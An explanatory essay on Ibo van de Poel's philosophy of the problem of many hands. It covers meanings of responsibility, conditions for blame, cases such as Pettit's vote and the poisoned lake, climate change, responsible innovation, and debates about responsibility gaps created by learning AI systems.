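# Ibo van de Poel on the Problem of Many Hands and Responsibility for AI

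## What is the problem of many hands?

The problem of many hands arises when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome, usually a harm, but not reasonable to hold any one member responsible for it. Oil spills, bank failures and climate change are common examples. Many people contribute to each, and most of them can offer a decent excuse, either that their part was tiny or that the harm would have happened without them.

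Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, has written about the problem at length, above all in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), a book with Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart. The three want to know how organisations and societies can avoid ending up with nobody to hold responsible except the collective as a whole, and they think this first requires a clear account of responsibility.

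### Where the term comes from

The political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the phrase "the problem of many hands". Thompson (1980) argued that so many public officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual answers were to blame whoever was at the top or to blame everyone together. Thompson thought that both distorted the idea of responsibility, but was fairly hopeful about individual responsibility and preferred to judge officials one by one, by what they had caused and whether they had acted freely and knowingly.

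The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, restate her argument that many hands was one of four barriers to accountability that arose as society handed important functions to computers. The others were the habits of treating software bugs as unavoidable and of blaming the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it. Mark Bovens, in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), studied complex organisations in general and set out four possible solutions: treat the organisation itself as a person, let those at the top answer for everyone, let all the members answer for the whole, or let each answer for their own conduct.

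These writers do not all mean quite the same problem. *Risk and Responsibility* (Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist, 2013) distinguishes two. The first is a problem of evidence, where nobody can find out who did what, and a good inquiry might solve it. The second is normative and remains even when all the facts are known, because there is nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible. The 2015 book is mainly about the second problem.

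### Five meanings of responsibility

Whether anyone is responsible depends on what "responsible" means, and van de Poel's opening chapter distinguishes nine senses of the word. Four are purely descriptive: causing something, having a task, having authority over something, and having the capacity to act responsibly. For example, an earthquake is responsible for the deaths it causes, and a train driver is responsible for driving the train because that is the driver's task. None of these four senses settles a moral question. Van de Poel's example is Adolf Eichmann, who had the task of transporting Jews to the concentration camps but had no moral obligation to see it done, and perhaps had an obligation to see that it was not done.

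The other five senses are normative, which means they evaluate someone or demand something. Suppose a van driver, late with a delivery, runs a red light and knocks down a cyclist.

| Meaning | What it is | In the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility-as-virtue | The disposition to take on responsibilities willingly and with judgement | The driver is, or is not, the sort of person who takes care on the road |
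| Responsibility-as-obligation | The duty to see to it that some state of affairs comes about | Before the crash, the driver had to see to it that the van endangered nobody |
| Accountability | The duty to explain and justify one's actions and their outcomes to others | The driver owes the cyclist an explanation for running the light |
| Blameworthiness | Being a fitting target of blame for an action or outcome | It is fitting to blame the driver for the cyclist's injuries |
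| Liability | The duty to repair or compensate for a harm | The driver has to pay for the bicycle and the medical care |

The first two are forward-looking, meaning they concern what has yet to happen. The last three are backward-looking, although accountability and liability also require the driver to do something from now on. Most of the five fit the form "*i* is responsible for φ to *j*", where *i* is the agent, φ is an action or a state of affairs, and *j* is the person to whom *i* owes it. Virtue is the exception, since we can call someone a responsible person without saying for what or to whom.

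The five senses of responsibility are connected. A person is often blameworthy for an outcome because they failed in an earlier obligation to prevent it. In van de Poel's example, a shipping company is to blame for a disaster because it neglected its duty to hire qualified staff and inspect its equipment. But one sense can also apply without another. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) imagine that a seizure causes you to slap someone in the middle of a conversation. The other person may rightly ask why you did it, because a reasonable suspicion that you were in control is enough to make you accountable. Once you have explained, blaming you would be inappropriate. If the slap injured them, it still seems right that you should help and call a doctor, so you keep some liability without being to blame. Some philosophers hold that only a blameworthy person can be morally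 liable, while others think that having caused the harm is sometimes enough.

### When blame is fair

Blameworthiness is the sense that philosophers have studied most. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist collect five conditions that commonly appear in accounts of when it is fair to blame someone. For the van driver they come to this:

1. **Moral agency.** The driver has the capacity to act responsibly, and is not, say, a small child who has climbed into the van.
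2. **Causality.** The driver's action had some causal part in the cyclist's injury.
3. **Wrongdoing.** The driver did something wrong, in this case by running the light.
4. **Freedom.** Nobody and nothing compelled the driver to do it.
5. **Knowledge.** The driver knew, or could reasonably have known, that someone might get hurt.

One dispute about the list is whether freedom requires that the driver could have acted otherwise. Van de Poel and Sand think it does not. Another dispute is whether the conditions are strict requirements or reasons for blaming someone, which can be stronger or weaker. If they are reasons, the absence of a responsible person becomes a matter of degree, and a clear gap is harder to find.

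A lone driver usually meets either all of the conditions or none of them. In a large organisation, different people tend to meet different conditions. An engineer may know about the danger but have no power to act on it, while the manager who has that power does not know. Hundreds of others may help to cause the harm without doing anything wrong. The harm can then look like somebody's fault even though nobody meets all five conditions.

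This is easy to overstate, however. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that an executive can be responsible for a drilling crew's blunder without having foreseen that particular blunder, if the executive should have known that such blunders were likely, for instance because the crew had strong incentives to finish fast. By this standard, much of what looks like innocent ignorance is negligence. Whether anyone caused the outcome also depends on how it is described. Perhaps nobody satisfies a strict causal test for "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but some people may well have caused "the failure to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well".

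Even so, Thompson does not believe that assigning blame carefully solves the problem. After a great disaster, each person may get all the blame they deserve, and the harm may still be far larger than the sum of the individual faults.

### How the book defines the problem

The 2015 book defines a problem of many hands as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not reasonable to hold any of the individuals in it morally responsible for that outcome. So if a crowd of strangers causes some harm and it makes no sense to hold the crowd responsible either, there is no problem of many hands.

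So it matters what counts as a collective. The book allows three kinds:

- organised groups, such as a company or a ministry;
- people engaged in a joint action, who share an aim that they can only achieve together;
- occasional collections of individuals, who share no aim but of whom one could reasonably expect that they would organise themselves, or act jointly, to avoid a harm or do some good.

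The third kind is the most contentious, because it holds people jointly responsible for not having formed a group. The book's long case study of this kind is about a manure-processing plant in the Netherlands. Farmers, agricultural organisations, the Ministry of Agriculture and the European Community all had some role in it, and none was in charge of the others.

Since "responsible" has five normative meanings, the definition yields five versions of the problem, and a group can have one without the others. A company may owe the public an explanation that no single employee could owe. It may have to pay damages for which no employee is liable. Or it may have an obligation to keep a plant safe although nobody in the plant has that obligation, a gap that exists before anything has gone wrong. Virtue fits the definition least well, because the definition concerns responsibility for an outcome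 and virtue is a trait of character.

In a 2012 paper about climate change, van de Poel and several colleagues defined the problem differently, as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that one may consider morally problematic. On their view, whether a gap is problematic depends on why we distribute responsibility. If the aim is to prevent another accident, it may not matter much that nobody is to blame for the last one, as long as somebody now has a duty to prevent a repetition. But if the aim is to give victims what they are due, it is a problem that nobody has to compensate them.

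The two definitions cover overlapping but different cases. The earlier one does not mention a responsible collective, and it excludes gaps that do no moral harm. The later one is easier to apply because it requires establishing only who is responsible, not also whether the gap matters. But it seems to count as problems some cases that few people would worry about. It is hard to decide which gaps are worth closing without returning to the earlier question about the point of holding people responsible.

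The best-known argument that such gaps really occur comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist retell it. Three employees have to decide whether their company should install a safety device, which would cost each of them some pay. They agree to install it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the cost is bearable, and they take a majority vote on each question separately. A thinks that the danger is not serious, B that the device does not work, and C that the cost is too high. Each says yes to the other two questions. All three questions therefore pass by two votes to one, and the company installs the device even though each employee judged it not worth the money. Pettit concludes that the group is responsible for the decision but that none of the three employees is.

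A, B and C each meet the causality condition but not the wrongdoing condition. If A had voted no on whether the device works, that question would have failed and so would the whole proposal, and the same is true of B and C on other questions. But none of them did wrong, since they could have changed the result only by voting against their honest opinion.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) dispute Pettit's conclusion. They reply to both Pettit and Thompson that claims of gaps in individual responsibility are "too quick" and result mainly from a faulty method. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* (2018) notes that philosophers have used these gaps to argue that we must hold corporations responsible in their own right, because otherwise nobody would answer for some of what corporations do. If the gaps come from a badly chosen test, that argument loses its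 basis.

### The poisoned lake

Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson in which who is responsible can depend heavily on the test used. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of some substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it, so the lake is poisoned.

A first, strict test connects a person to an outcome only if the outcome would have been different had that person acted otherwise, given what the others actually did. Without A's dose, the lake would still contain two doses, which are enough to pollute it, so A made no difference. The same is true of B and C. By this test, nobody is responsible, even though the lake would be clean if none of the three had added a dose.

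Van de Poel and Sand think this is the wrong answer. They are inclined to say that all three are equally responsible, so they try a weaker test, by which a person is responsible if there is at least one possible scenario in which their pouring or not pouring makes the difference. A meets this test because, if B pours and C does not, the lake is poisoned when A pours and clean when A refrains. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three are responsible by this test.

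The two answers differ only because the condition changed. Van de Poel and Sand admit that the weaker condition may well be too weak, and conclude that some reasonable condition lies between the two, though they do not claim to have found it. They also start from the verdict that all three are responsible and adjust the condition to fit. Somebody who does not share that intuition could keep the strict condition and accept that there is a responsibility gap in the lake case.

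Thompson has a more principled reason for giving up the strict test. People in organisations are often replaceable, so "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true. But if this excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, so nobody is responsible for anything that several people were ready to do. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. This rule suits cases in which one person's act would have been enough. It would need adjusting for the poisoned lake, where no single dose is enough.

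A variant in a later paper by Björnsson, *Being implicated*, suggests how the weak test might go wrong. A large group of people dispose of a boat-paint solvent in a lake after a normally reliable source has told them, wrongly, that it is harmless. They put in enough to kill the fish many times over. Adam, who knows that the solvent contains a toxin, adds a small amount too. Björnsson thinks indignation at Adam is fitting for his recklessness, but not for the death of the fish. Yet the weak test connects Adam to the deaths, because there is surely some scenario in which his small amount would have tipped the balance. Björnsson's explanation is that the others are not at fault. When everyone in the group is at fault, each person's poor conduct is part of the normal explanation of the harm, and it is fitting to blame each of them for it.

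Even on the strict causal test, the original lake case may be one where nobody is responsible without being a problem of many hands as the book defines it. The three people do not know about one another. If each believed, with good reason, that a single dose would do no damage, then the knowledge condition fails, and weakening the causal test will not make them blameworthy for the poisoning. It is also doubtful that they form a collective in any of the book's three senses, since they can hardly be expected to organise with others whose existence they have no reason to suspect.

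Logicians have studied the strict end of this range. A chapter of the 2015 book, by Tiago de Lima and Royakkers, tries to state the book's account of responsibility and of many hands in formal logic. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count a person as responsible only if that person could at some point have guaranteed the opposite result alone. They prove that, where everybody can see the moves already made, a yes-or-no procedure is free of gaps exactly when every possible course of the decision passes through a point at which one person can settle it either way. They call this an "elected dictatorship". For example, if a dean may decide a matter or pass it to a committee, the dean is responsible whatever the committee does, and its members never are. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask who is responsible for the gap itself.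 They prove that if *n* agents act once each, in turn, then for any bad outcome somebody is responsible at some level no higher than the *n*th. Under the strict standard, ordinary shared decisions will nearly always leave a gap, but whether that standard is fair is a separate question.

### Climate change

Van de Poel keeps returning to climate change as a real case. Piazza (2021), in *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change*, reports that ethicists have treated it as a problem of many hands, while economists have treated it as a tragedy of the commons, in which users of a shared resource each do what is individually rational and together ruin it.

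The two tests from the lake example work poorly for climate change. On the strict test, hardly anybody is responsible, since the climate would be warming just the same if any one driver had taken the train. On the weak test, nearly everybody is responsible, because for almost any emitter one can imagine a scenario in which that emitter's share pushes total emissions past a dangerous threshold. Van de Poel and Sand call it "eccentric" to hold each individual responsible for all of excessive climate change, which is beyond any individual's control, but they find it obvious that we are at least collectively responsible. This fits, or nearly fits, the book's definition of the problem, though humanity as a whole is at best the third and loosest kind of collective.

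It also matters which meaning of responsibility is used. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist compare three principles for dividing the burden among countries. Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever caused the damage has to pay for it, so the duty to repair depends on past conduct. The principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" gives every country a share, but gives developed countries a larger one because they have emitted more. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the burden depends on who has the resources to act, regardless of history. A country that could fairly refuse blame under the first principle might still have a heavy obligation under the third.

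Philosophers disagree more sharply about the responsibility of individuals. Some hold individuals accountable and blameworthy for their part, while others place the responsibility with governments. Another argument is that people have no moral duty to restrain their own use of a common resource until a collective agreement exists, so nobody can properly blame them for its exhaustion. Nihlén Fahlquist takes a middle position, that individuals are not to blame for how the problem came about but have forward-looking responsibilities to help solve it. Van de Poel's view is similar. He thinks individuals should make reasonable contributions of their own and also see to it that collective agreements come about.

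## What can people be held responsible for, and what can they take responsibility for?

The 2015 book ends with two proposals for making sure that someone takes on each duty to prevent harm. One is a fair procedure for dividing the duties. The other is to build institutions in which people take them on without waiting for orders. Van de Poel's later work with the philosopher Martin Sand is closer to the second proposal. It is about the responsibility people may take when nobody could fairly assign it to them.

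### The book's two remedies

The philosopher Neelke Doorn wrote the chapter on procedures, having already worked out the idea in *A procedural approach to distributing responsibilities in R&D networks* (Doorn, 2010). That paper starts from research teams that several organisations run together. These teams often have no clear hierarchy, so the members have to negotiate who does what, and they disagree about when a person is responsible for something. One member may think that researchers ought to explain a technology's merits to the public, while another thinks this is somebody else's task because it isn't in the job description.

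Doorn's solution comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked how citizens with incompatible moral outlooks could still agree on fair terms for living together. Each person works back and forth between judgements about particular cases, general principles and background theories, adjusting any of them until they fit together. Rawls called the result a wide reflective equilibrium. People with different theories will reach different equilibria, but these may share an "overlapping consensus" that each person accepts for their own reasons. So team members need not agree on what makes someone responsible, as long as each can accept the division of tasks as fair.

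Doorn takes two norms for the procedure from a paper by van de Poel and Zwart. The procedure has to include everyone with a reasonable stake and leave them free to raise unwelcome arguments. The members also have to learn to see one another's views as legitimate. Otherwise the agreement may reflect little more than who had the most power.

The book's other remedy is responsibility-as-virtue, which Nihlén Fahlquist (2015) discusses in the chapter *Responsibility as a virtue and the problem of many hands*. On this view, responsible people need care, moral imagination and practical wisdom, so professional education should select for and develop these qualities as well as technical skill. Organisations may be able to have this virtue too. Williams (2008), in *Responsibility as a virtue*, holds that both individuals and organisations can show it, and connects the modern demand for it with how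 many of our particular responsibilities institutions specify.

A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubted that the procedural remedy would work. The reviewer questioned why people with different moral theories should agree on a fair division of responsibility if they disagree about what "fair" means, and warned that "the overlap may, in fact, be empty", or at least may not contain an answer to the question at hand.

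Doorn tried the procedure on a real project, which gives a partial answer. A group of companies, universities and research institutes was developing sensors to monitor patients with a chronic lung disease at home. From interviews with 13 people in the project, Doorn listed eight moral issues, such as how secure the system had to be. Eight participants then met in a room equipped for anonymous discussion and voting. They assigned each issue to some part of the project, discussed the results, and assigned the issues again. In the first round, they scattered the issues widely. In the second, they moved towards giving more of them to the project management and the clinical partners, though some differences remained. A questionnaire had also measured each participant's general moral outlook, but this did not predict how they assigned the issues.

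So people can move closer to agreement on who should do what without settling what fairness is. But the participants were colleagues who wanted the same project to succeed. There was no comparison group, and Doorn admits that any well-run workshop might have had the same effect. Agreeing that the management should coordinate things is also easier than agreeing on who will do the work.

### Two problems with holding innovators responsible

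Responsible innovation aims to align research and new technology with society's values and needs from the start. Its supporters want innovators to accept more responsibility than they usually have. In *Varieties of responsibility*, Van de Poel and Sand (2018) see two problems with this.

First, blaming innovators is often unfair. Innovators are normally moral agents, but the other four usual conditions for blame are all open to dispute. Many people contribute to an innovation, and its effects on society are indirect and hard to predict, so causality and knowledge are both doubtful. It may be unclear whether anyone did wrong, since a new technology may have no accepted standards to violate. Competitors or employers may also leave an innovator little freedom. For example, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic refrigerants, and no one worked out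 until the 1970s that they could damage the ozone layer.

Holding people responsible for failures can also make them less willing to prevent future ones. Van de Poel and Sand discuss two engineering disasters. In one, in 1982, a crew in Texas had to hoist the last section of a television antenna onto a tower, and asked the firm that had designed the antenna to check their lifting plan. The firm declined because it feared becoming liable if it approved the plan. The lifting equipment failed and five people died.

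The second disaster involved the DC-10 airliner, whose fuselage Convair was building for McDonnell Douglas. In 1972 a Convair engineer warned the company's managers that a cargo door was likely to burst open in flight. They did not pass the warning on, partly because they feared that Convair would have to pay for the redesign. In 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 burst open near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

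Both cases are about liability, so they are weaker evidence about blame. They also don't show that less liability would have been better overall. If nobody had to pay for a faulty door, manufacturers would have even less reason to fix one. The trouble was that whoever looked into the problem or spoke up about it risked having to pay.

### Three answers

Van de Poel and Sand distinguish holding someone responsible from taking responsibility, which means accepting a responsibility voluntarily. Others need good grounds to hold you responsible, but you may accept more responsibility than they could fairly demand. They mention Albert Einstein, who in 1939 signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Einstein did not work on the American bomb, and it would be harsh to blame him for Hiroshima. But he later called signing the letter a great mistake and campaigned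 for international control of nuclear weapons. Taking on responsibilities like this is often supererogatory, meaning good but not obligatory.

It also helps to specify what an innovator is responsible for, which can be a process as well as an outcome. A product's developers can answer for whether they tested it properly, consulted the people it would affect, and watched for problems after its release, even if nobody can answer for all its effects over thirty years.

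The remaining answer is to match each kind of responsibility to its purpose. Blame is about what people deserve, liability about compensating victims, and obligation about preventing harm. These aims can conflict, as in the DC-10 case, but they need not. For example, a country can compensate accident victims from a common fund without determining fault, which leaves engineers freer to talk about what went wrong.

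Van de Poel and Sand think that accountability, virtue and the willingness to take responsibility matter most for responsible innovation. Accountability is easier to justify than blame, as the example of the slap during a seizure showed, and other people can learn from the explanation that the accountable person gives. Virtue matters because nobody can write a complete list of duties for a technology whose effects are still unknown, so somebody has to notice new problems and be willing to deal with them.

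This ranking seems reasonable, though accountability is more harmful than it looks. An engineer who honestly explains a failure may be supplying evidence for a lawsuit, so asking for explanations could discourage candour, as liability does, unless accountability and liability are kept separate.

### How much control does responsibility require?

The 2018 paper leaves open how much people can take responsibility for. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand approach this question through the common view that people are responsible only for what they control.

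They take their account of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who distinguish two kinds. Regulative control includes the ability to act otherwise or bring about a different result. Guidance control requires only that the action comes from your own capacity to respond to reasons. Suppose a learner driver steers right to hit a parked bicycle, but a malicious instructor with a second set of controls would have forced the car right if the learner hadn't. The learner lacked regulative control because they could not have made the car go left. But they had guidance control, and it seems fair to blame them.

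Van de Poel and Sand argue that guidance control is also enough for a forward-looking responsibility. For example, the director of a public transport company is responsible for seeing to it that passengers travel safely. Following the political philosopher Robert Goodin, they take this to mean making sure that a process is under way that will bring about the result, checking on it from time to time, and stepping in if it stops working. The director has to see to it that the company hires qualified drivers and buys and maintains safe vehicles. A director who does this may have met the responsibility even if a storm or a terrorist attack kills passengers. Neglecting the brakes would be a failure even if every bus arrived safely.

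Van de Poel and Sand require only that the director be able to ensure safety "under normal circumstances". Requiring this in all circumstances would demand regulative control, since the director would need a second process to switch to whenever something blocked the first. They say little about what "normal" means, though a good deal depends on it. A freak storm may excuse the director, but where there are storms every winter, coping with them is surely part of the job.

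Their example of taking responsibility is a resident who worries about traffic safety in her neighbourhood. She cannot install traffic lights or lower the speed limit, so it would be unreasonable for others to make her responsible for road safety, which is the job of the civil servants or the city council. But if they do nothing, she can decide to take responsibility herself and then seek the control she needs by putting up warning signs, organising the neighbours or running for the council.

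| | When others may assign the responsibility | When it is reasonable to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The person knows at least one feasible process that leads to the outcome | The person reasonably believes that they know of such a process or can find one |
| Supervision | The person can monitor the process and intervene, so that it produces the outcome under normal circumstances | There are actions by which the person could monitor the process and intervene, and the outcome would respond to them |
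| Control | The person already has guidance control over this supervision | The person reasonably believes that they have such control or can acquire it |

Normally we fit a person's responsibilities to the control they already have. The resident does the reverse, accepting the responsibility and then trying to get the control. She doesn't need to be certain of success, but she needs a reasonable prospect of getting that control before too long. Van de Poel and Sand are a little more lenient about climate change, where nobody can predict success, because a wholehearted attempt improves the chances and may motivate others to join. But it is unreasonable for a doctor to keep trying to save a patient who cannot be saved.

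### When to take responsibility, and when not to

Taking responsibility resembles making a promise, and it can be unwise for the same reasons. It creates new obligations, which may conflict with the ones you already have. Besides doing what you took responsibility for, you have to acquire the means to do it, which can take a lot of time and effort. Those means may bring duties of their own. For example, if the resident wins a seat on the council, she will have to deal with many issues besides traffic.

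More control can also bring new dangers. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit global warming. One can see it as humanity's attempt to take responsibility for climate change by gaining more control over it. But the techniques may carry risks that nobody can control, and trying to control those may create still others. Individuals, too, should not try to control some things too directly, such as their own happiness.

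Sometimes, though, a person is morally obliged to take on a new responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand name three considerations that count towards this:

- how serious and urgent the problem is;
- whether the person has, or can acquire, unique capabilities to deal with it;
- how the person is connected to it, for example by being to blame for it, being liable for it, or having authority over the area in which it arises.

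They think that causing the problem, without blame or liability, is probably not enough, though it may add weight to the other considerations.

Van de Poel and Sand's claim that people are sometimes obliged to accept responsibility is hard to reconcile with what they say about diplomats. Governments sometimes ask a diplomat to solve a conflict that no diplomat can control. Van de Poel and Sand say that this gives the diplomat only a political or legal task, which becomes a moral responsibility if the diplomat voluntarily accepts it. But people who are obliged to accept a task do not accept it altogether voluntarily. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two claims is to say that we can blame people for refusing a responsibility they were obliged to accept, but not for failing to carry it out, because they never had it.

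### The Food Warden study

In *The Food Warden*, Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel (2017) asked a small group of people outside philosophy in the Netherlands how they would divide responsibility for a new technology. The technology, also called the Food Warden, was designed by a University of Groningen team for a student competition in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for specific functions. It is a pocket of modified soil bacteria inside a package of meat that would show whether the meat had gone off, replacing the expiry date. The team had tried to make it safe by design, with harmless bacteria, a strong pocket, and a food supply that the bacteria could not survive without. This approach seems to give developers most of the responsibility for safety, and the researchers wanted to know whether other people would agree.

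Eleven people from government, industry and research took part in a session on 30 September 2015. They listed things that could go wrong and, with the researchers, settled on 11 issues. They then voted in three rounds on which phase of the product's life should deal with each issue, from research and development through market approval, industrial use, retail and consumer use to waste disposal. In the final round, all or a clear majority assigned five issues to research and development. Most of these concerned whether the sensor would work reliably and whether the bacteria would spread or change.

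The participants then heard about an imaginary accident. Children fall ill after eating hamburgers at a snack bar, and the owner finds that some of the Food Warden pockets have ripped open, though nobody knows when. Most participants blamed the snack bar, as the retailer. Far fewer blamed the developers, although nine of the 11 thought they should have foreseen such an accident.

Robaey and colleagues had expected the blame to match the earlier duties more closely. They suggest that people look for root causes when they want to prevent harm, but for the nearest cause after it has happened. Some participants also treated the retailer as guilty until someone could show that the mistake was made elsewhere.

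However, the result may be less odd than it seems. The developers could have had most of the duties and fulfilled them all, in which case they would deserve no blame. Some participants reasoned roughly like this, saying that the Food Warden had been tested and could not have affected the meat. The votes on duties also covered 11 dangers, while the vote on blame was about one accident. The researchers do not generalise from such a small group, which included no consumer organisations and only one person who worked in development.

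The participants disagreed more about misuse and unclear instructions. About half of them assigned the problem of unclear instructions to market approval, and the rest divided it among industry, retailers and developers. The researchers point out that a manual can make a product safer, but can also let the producer shift liability onto users who do not follow it. They propose that developers, regulators and users negotiate the instructions together to decide who is responsible for what.

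### Can firms choose their own burdens?

If innovators' extra responsibilities are voluntary, a firm may take on only those that are cheap or look good. Von Schomberg and Blok (2023), in *It takes two to tango*, find a related ambiguity in the whole discussion of responsible innovation, which they think has difficulty accommodating both private and public interests.

Van de Poel and Sand give a partial answer. They argue that taking responsibility adds to the responsibilities others can fairly assign, rather than replacing them. For example, a firm that sponsors a local school still has to make sure its products are safe. A firm may also be obliged to take on a problem it would rather avoid, particularly if it is to blame for the problem and has expertise nobody else has.

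But the responsibility others can assign to a firm depends largely on the control it already has, and a firm can deliberately avoid acquiring control. The antenna designers did something like this when they refused to look at the lifting plan. They arguably should have taken responsibility, since lives were at stake and they knew the antenna best, but telling them so would not have removed their reason for refusing.

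In the 2018 paper, van de Poel and Sand concede that institutional change may also be needed. In the antenna case, it looks like the more important part of the solution. A legal duty to review such plans would have let others assign the responsibility, and protection from liability for reviews done in good faith would have made it much less risky to accept.

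## Do AI systems create a responsibility gap of their own?

The antenna designers could have checked the lifting plan if they had been willing to. Responsibility is harder to judge when nobody could have had the necessary knowledge or control, however willing they were. Some philosophers think AI systems that learn produce such cases. The result would be a responsibility gap, where responsibility for an outcome seems called for but no person can fittingly bear it.

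### Matthias's argument

The best-known version of this argument, from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts with ordinary machines. The maker specifies what the machine will do, usually in a manual, which lets the user predict and control it. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is responsible because candles are not supposed to explode.

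Matthias thinks this arrangement breaks down for machines that learn:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act on them.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, in response to surroundings that its maker cannot predict.
3. The maker often cannot inspect what the machine has learned. A neural network stores it in a mass of numerical connection strengths, so people can only test how the network behaves.
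4. The user often cannot supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that the user lacks.
5. So neither the maker nor the user has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias adds that we cannot do without such machines, so the gap will keep growing. In one of his examples, an imagined version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the apartment, and injures a child. The maker did not program it to gallop, and the parents had no particular reason to expect it.

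The argument is mainly that the maker lacked knowledge, one of the five usual conditions for blame. It is also that the maker lacked control, which the five conditions cover only loosely, under freedom. Nobody forced the maker to do anything, but the maker could not choose how the dog would run. If everyone took reasonable precautions, the wrongdoing condition is not met either.

This differs from a gap that many contributors create, where somebody often knows about the danger but cannot act on it. In Matthias's cases, nobody has the crucial knowledge. Suppose a single inventor builds, trains and owns the robot dog. The inventor may still be as surprised as anyone when the dog runs into a child. Better communication can help an organisation whose members each know something about the danger, but it can't help the inventor, because nobody else has the missing knowledge.

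The argument has two weak points. First, Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, so his conclusion is broader than his premises support. Second, lack of foresight is a good excuse against blame, but not necessarily against other duties. The person who slapped someone during a seizure still had to explain and help, and the robot's maker or owner might likewise owe the child's family an explanation and the medical costs.

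The other weak point is what a maker has to foresee. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from traffic in a building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He admits the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". He also thinks statistics about how well most lifts perform don't help decide who is responsible, because they don't rule out errors. Thompson's standard for executives suggests otherwise. If an executive can be responsible for a blunder because such blunders were likely, then a maker who knows that a robot will try out new ways of moving can foresee that one of them may hurt somebody. The maker is not necessarily to blame, since the risk may have been small and worth taking. But we would then have to ask whether the human decision to sell the robot was reasonable.

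### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. Their list draws on several earlier accounts of responsibility, including one by van de Poel and another by van de Poel and Sand, and matches the five meanings only roughly.

| Gap | Example | Closest of the five meanings |
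|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A self-driving car crashes, and everyone involved has a fair excuse | Blameworthiness, and partly liability |
| Moral accountability | A doctor cannot explain to a patient how a system reached its diagnosis | Accountability |
| Public accountability | A state cannot explain its mistakes about welfare benefits, because a private contractor runs the software | Accountability |
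| Active responsibility | Engineers look only at a system's technical benefits and overlook the harm it may do | Responsibility-as-obligation and responsibility-as-virtue |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define culpability as blameworthiness, but they worry about gaps in it partly because victims may go without compensation. Van de Poel would class this as a gap in liability.

The two accountability gaps differ mainly in who is owed the explanation, a patient in one case and the public in the other. In the medical example, though, the doctor is accountable, but she cannot give the patient the explanation she owes. She may still be able to explain why she relied on the system, which is perhaps the part she owes most clearly.

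Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gaps match the 2015 book's definition least closely for active responsibility. Their example of a gap in "obligation" is a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that it isn't her job to limit the harm her products may do to people's privacy. But she has that obligation whether or not she believes it, and by the book's definition there would be a gap only if no individual had it. Their example of a gap in "virtue" is soldiers who know they must use an AI weapon lawfully, but who have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Poor training is not a flaw of character, and van de Poel's idea of virtue concerns willingness to take on responsibilities more than ability to carry them out.

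So some of these gaps are cases where people have responsibilities they fail to recognise or cannot meet. In these cases, training people and making systems easier to explain would be more useful than looking for somebody else to hold responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend a similar approach, which they call "meaningful human control". It means designing systems of technology, people and rules to respond to the relevant human reasons and capacities.

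### Is it an old problem in a new place?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that many hands produced culpability gaps in bureaucracies and companies long before AI did. They think AI makes the problem worse and adds a new element, because learning systems are so hard to predict and explain. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues instead that the AI gap reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we understand AI's agency. If we keep looking for responsible individuals, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands, but if we give up on individuals, we have to accept that collectives can be responsible agents. Llorca Albareda does not deny that AI gaps have some specific features, but thinks AI ethicists have had trouble identifying them because they give too little attention to the boundaries of their field.

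Real cases give this view some support. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) lists those who might be responsible: the software's developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state regulator. Contributions may also be spread over many years, as when developers write face recognition software for medical use and the police later use it for surveillance.

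Coeckelbergh adds that there are "many things" as well as many hands. If an aircraft crashes after a faulty sensor feeds wrong data to its software, it may be unclear whether the AI caused the crash. This mostly extends the problem of many hands, since people designed, sold and maintained each thing, and Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible. But two parts that each work as their makers intended may still cause harm together, and perhaps nobody had the job of checking the combination. That would be a gap in responsibility-as-obligation, which a regulator could close by making one firm responsible for the whole system.

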